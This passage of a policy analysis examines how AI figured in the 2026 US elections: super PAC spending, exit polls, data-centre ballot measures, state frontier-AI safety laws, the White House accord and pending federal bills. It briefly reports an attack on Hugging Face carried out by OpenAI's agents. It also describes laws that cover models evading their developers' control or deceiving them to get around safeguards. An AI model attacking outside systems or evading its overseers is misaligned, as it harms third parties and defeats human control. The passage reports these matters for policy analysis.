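| Candidates in safe seats | 40 | 0 |
| Candidates in close seats | 10 | 20 |
| Expected wins with the money | 45 | 10 |
| Win rate | 90% | 50% |
| Expected wins without the money | 44 | 8 |
| Seats gained | 1 | 2 |

Group A has by far the better record, yet Group B changed twice as many results.

Leading the Future did resemble Group A. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reported in the spring, for example, that it backed Senate candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma who were already the favourites. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost. Several Republicans backed by Public First also lost. The published totals don't show how many of Public First's 17 candidates were in close races, so we can't conclude from them that it changed more results than Leading the Future.

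White, in *Election results*, shows that super PACs were less successful when measured by money than by seats. In her tracker, which combines AI and cryptocurrency money, they got what they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but 28% of the money went to the losing side. The easy wins cost little, while the losses included some very expensive races.

Win rates also don't measure access, which is probably what Leading the Future wanted from safe candidates. A senator from a safe seat may serve for decades and is likely to take a call from someone who helped early. This strategy doesn't always work. Donalds accepted the group's help in Florida and then supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

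### What the exit polls measured

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, and 56% called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. But the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, points to an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue for their vote. In a Gallup poll, the subject ranked tenth of 11, ahead of only climate change.

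These results are compatible, because NBC let voters call any number of issues major factors, while the New York Times and Siena made them choose one. AI had become a normal thing to care about in an election, but probably very few people would have changed their vote because of it.

NBC's question also combined AI with data centres, so the 56% includes people who cared only about a local data centre. NBC asked separately about harm to society, but respondents could have been thinking of unemployment rather than AI dominance.

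The state results also show little connection between how important voters considered AI and whether they thought it would hurt society. According to the Cato Institute, 57% of Texan voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, compared with 55% in Ohio. Yet slightly more Ohioans than Texans (58% against 56%) thought AI would hurt society. Voters who considered the subject important were more likely to choose Democrats, but that doesn't show that AI won them over, since people who already disliked the party in power could easily have added AI to their complaints.

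### Votes on data centres

Local ballot measures come closer to isolating an issue because people vote on one proposal at a time. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, while NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them. The proposals ranged from bans to zoning changes and requirements for approval. Twenty-one of those that passed were in Ohio, so the results don't represent the whole country.

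Even so, 40 out of 41 is extraordinary. Unlike campaigners against superintelligence, campaigners against data centres had a proposal that a town could adopt by itself. They also had local complaints to draw on. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes critics who objected to noise, falling property values, and energy and water use.

### A mandate, a wave or electricity bills?

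Some Democrats read the results as a mandate on AI, as did the advocacy group Climate Power, but all of them wanted the results to mean this. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, reports that Representative Greg Casar described an "early tremor" of a much bigger earthquake. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite" for a campaign. Climate Power published an exit poll by Hart Research that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026).

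The simplest alternative explanation is that voters turned against Republicans in general, and most candidates who criticised AI companies were Democrats. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big wins* (2026) describes a swing across almost the whole electorate. The Democrats' margin grew by 34 points among voters under 30, 21 among Latinos and 16 among men. KJZZ attributes the Latino swing to prices and deportations, not AI. CBS News (2026) likewise found that economic issues had hurt the president's party.

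Even South Carolina mostly fits this account. Nationally, the Democrats' margin grew by 13 points among women and 16 among men, or roughly 14 or 15 overall. In South Carolina it grew by more than 18. The comparison is rough because it uses both presidential and congressional votes, but the national swing alone would have brought Graham close to defeat. Andrews may have gained the rest by attacking Graham over data centres or by being the better candidate.

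The wave explains the ballot measures much less well. A Republican could vote for every Republican on the ballot and still vote against a data centre, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building one in their community. Concerns about electricity bills, water and noise are enough to explain those votes.

So the wave probably decided most seats, local anger decided the ballot measures, and a more general distrust of AI helped Democrats slightly. Estimating that help more accurately would require comparing Democrats who campaigned on AI with those in similar districts who didn't. The results provide almost no evidence of a mandate to prevent AI dominance. Voters had little chance to give one, because hardly any candidates ran on a ban on superintelligence, and those who did also ran on the cost of living.

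Politicians may still behave as if they had a mandate. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, thought that members of Congress would now fear voters more than the industry's money. If he is right, a doubtful reading of the election could affect the law.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

The strongest American laws on losing control of AI predate the November election. California's law, which Wiener wrote and Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One of the causes it lists is a model evading the control of its developer or user.

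Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

California's law covers part of what people fear about AI dominance, but its definitions depend on visible harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted as a loss of control under this law. If people gradually gave AI systems control over decisions until they could no longer take it back, there might be no incident to report.

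New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban, the bill's strongest provision, was removed in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul before the $8 million attack on Bores over the law.

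In spring 2026, Illinois legislators passed their own safety bill for frontier models, the most capable AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The bill is similar to the other two, which mainly require developers to disclose what they do.

This kind of law can help people notice that humans are losing control of AI. It also gives a whistleblower something specific to point to if a company doesn't follow its published plan. But a company can obey the California and New York laws and still build superintelligence, as long as it describes the risks and reports any incidents.

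Support for such laws does not split neatly along party lines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed a similar bill. The White House told Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia still beat a sitting Republican senator in the June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%.

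### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the election, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement.

Unlike the three state laws, the accord refers to superintelligence in its title, and it came two weeks after Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. But no court can enforce it. Trump described it as "morally binding", and the Associated Press reported it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. If an auditor finds that a company has lost control of a system, nobody has the legal power under the accord to make that company stop.

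It resembles the promises that 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024, except that a president is involved. That could make it more embarrassing to break, but it could also make Congress less inclined to act if enough members decide the White House has dealt with the problem.

### Congress after the election

By the start of December, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as a spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 31 votes beyond the Democrats' 259 in the House and 11 beyond their 56 in the Senate, assuming every Democrat agreed. Opponents of regulation can therefore lose an election badly and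 still block federal legislation for two more years.

The most important bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of their draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze. Fiefia, one of the signatories, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

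The July bill defines critical safety incidents much as California does, and *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists both loss of control and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the commerce secretary could also suspend the development or release of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, which goes further than California does. The government could, in principle, use that power to stop a company from building a system that was about to escape control, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time.

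In exchange, the July version would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would cover most of what the California and New York laws do.

The election seems to have changed this bargain. On 19 November Trahan released a revised outline with what she called "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

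The technology industry wants a single national standard for AI. Matt Schruers, who leads one of its trade associations, argues that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules and that small companies suffer most. His association's chief economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument about compliance is stronger, because if federal law set only a minimum standard, a company would still have to check the law in every state.

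Other proposals are at an earlier stage. After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against systems that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. In November, Moran became a co-chair of a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

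That month three House members also published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. One of them was Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First had supported. Leading the Future had supported Obernolte in his primary. Each group seems to have given money to someone who already agreed with it. Maloy had already introduced legislation on nuclear risks from AI, and Obernolte was one of the most prominent Republicans on the subject before the primary.

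Democrats may lose some time arguing over who is in charge. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Any bill that has not become law expires when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Trahan and Lieu would have to start again.

Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China had a better chance of passing first. A November scandal over Nvidia's Chinese connections led House leaders of both parties to support adding these limits to the annual defence bill. The proposals already existed, and the scandal gave their sponsors an opening, much as Kingdon would have predicted. Scarcer chips could slow AI development in China, but the scandal was about spying and national security, and American companies could keep developing AI as before.

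### Britain and the European Union

The European Union has gone further than the United States, though no election there was fought on AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how European officials scrambled in 2023 to change their AI Act to cover systems like ChatGPT. Since August 2025 the act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Companies can show they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control as one of four such risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for the largest developers is far more than California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The act regulates how companies handle these risks but does not forbid superintelligence.

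Britain has no comparable law, and its AI Security Institute depends on companies to give it access to new models. The government's 7 September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for one comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.
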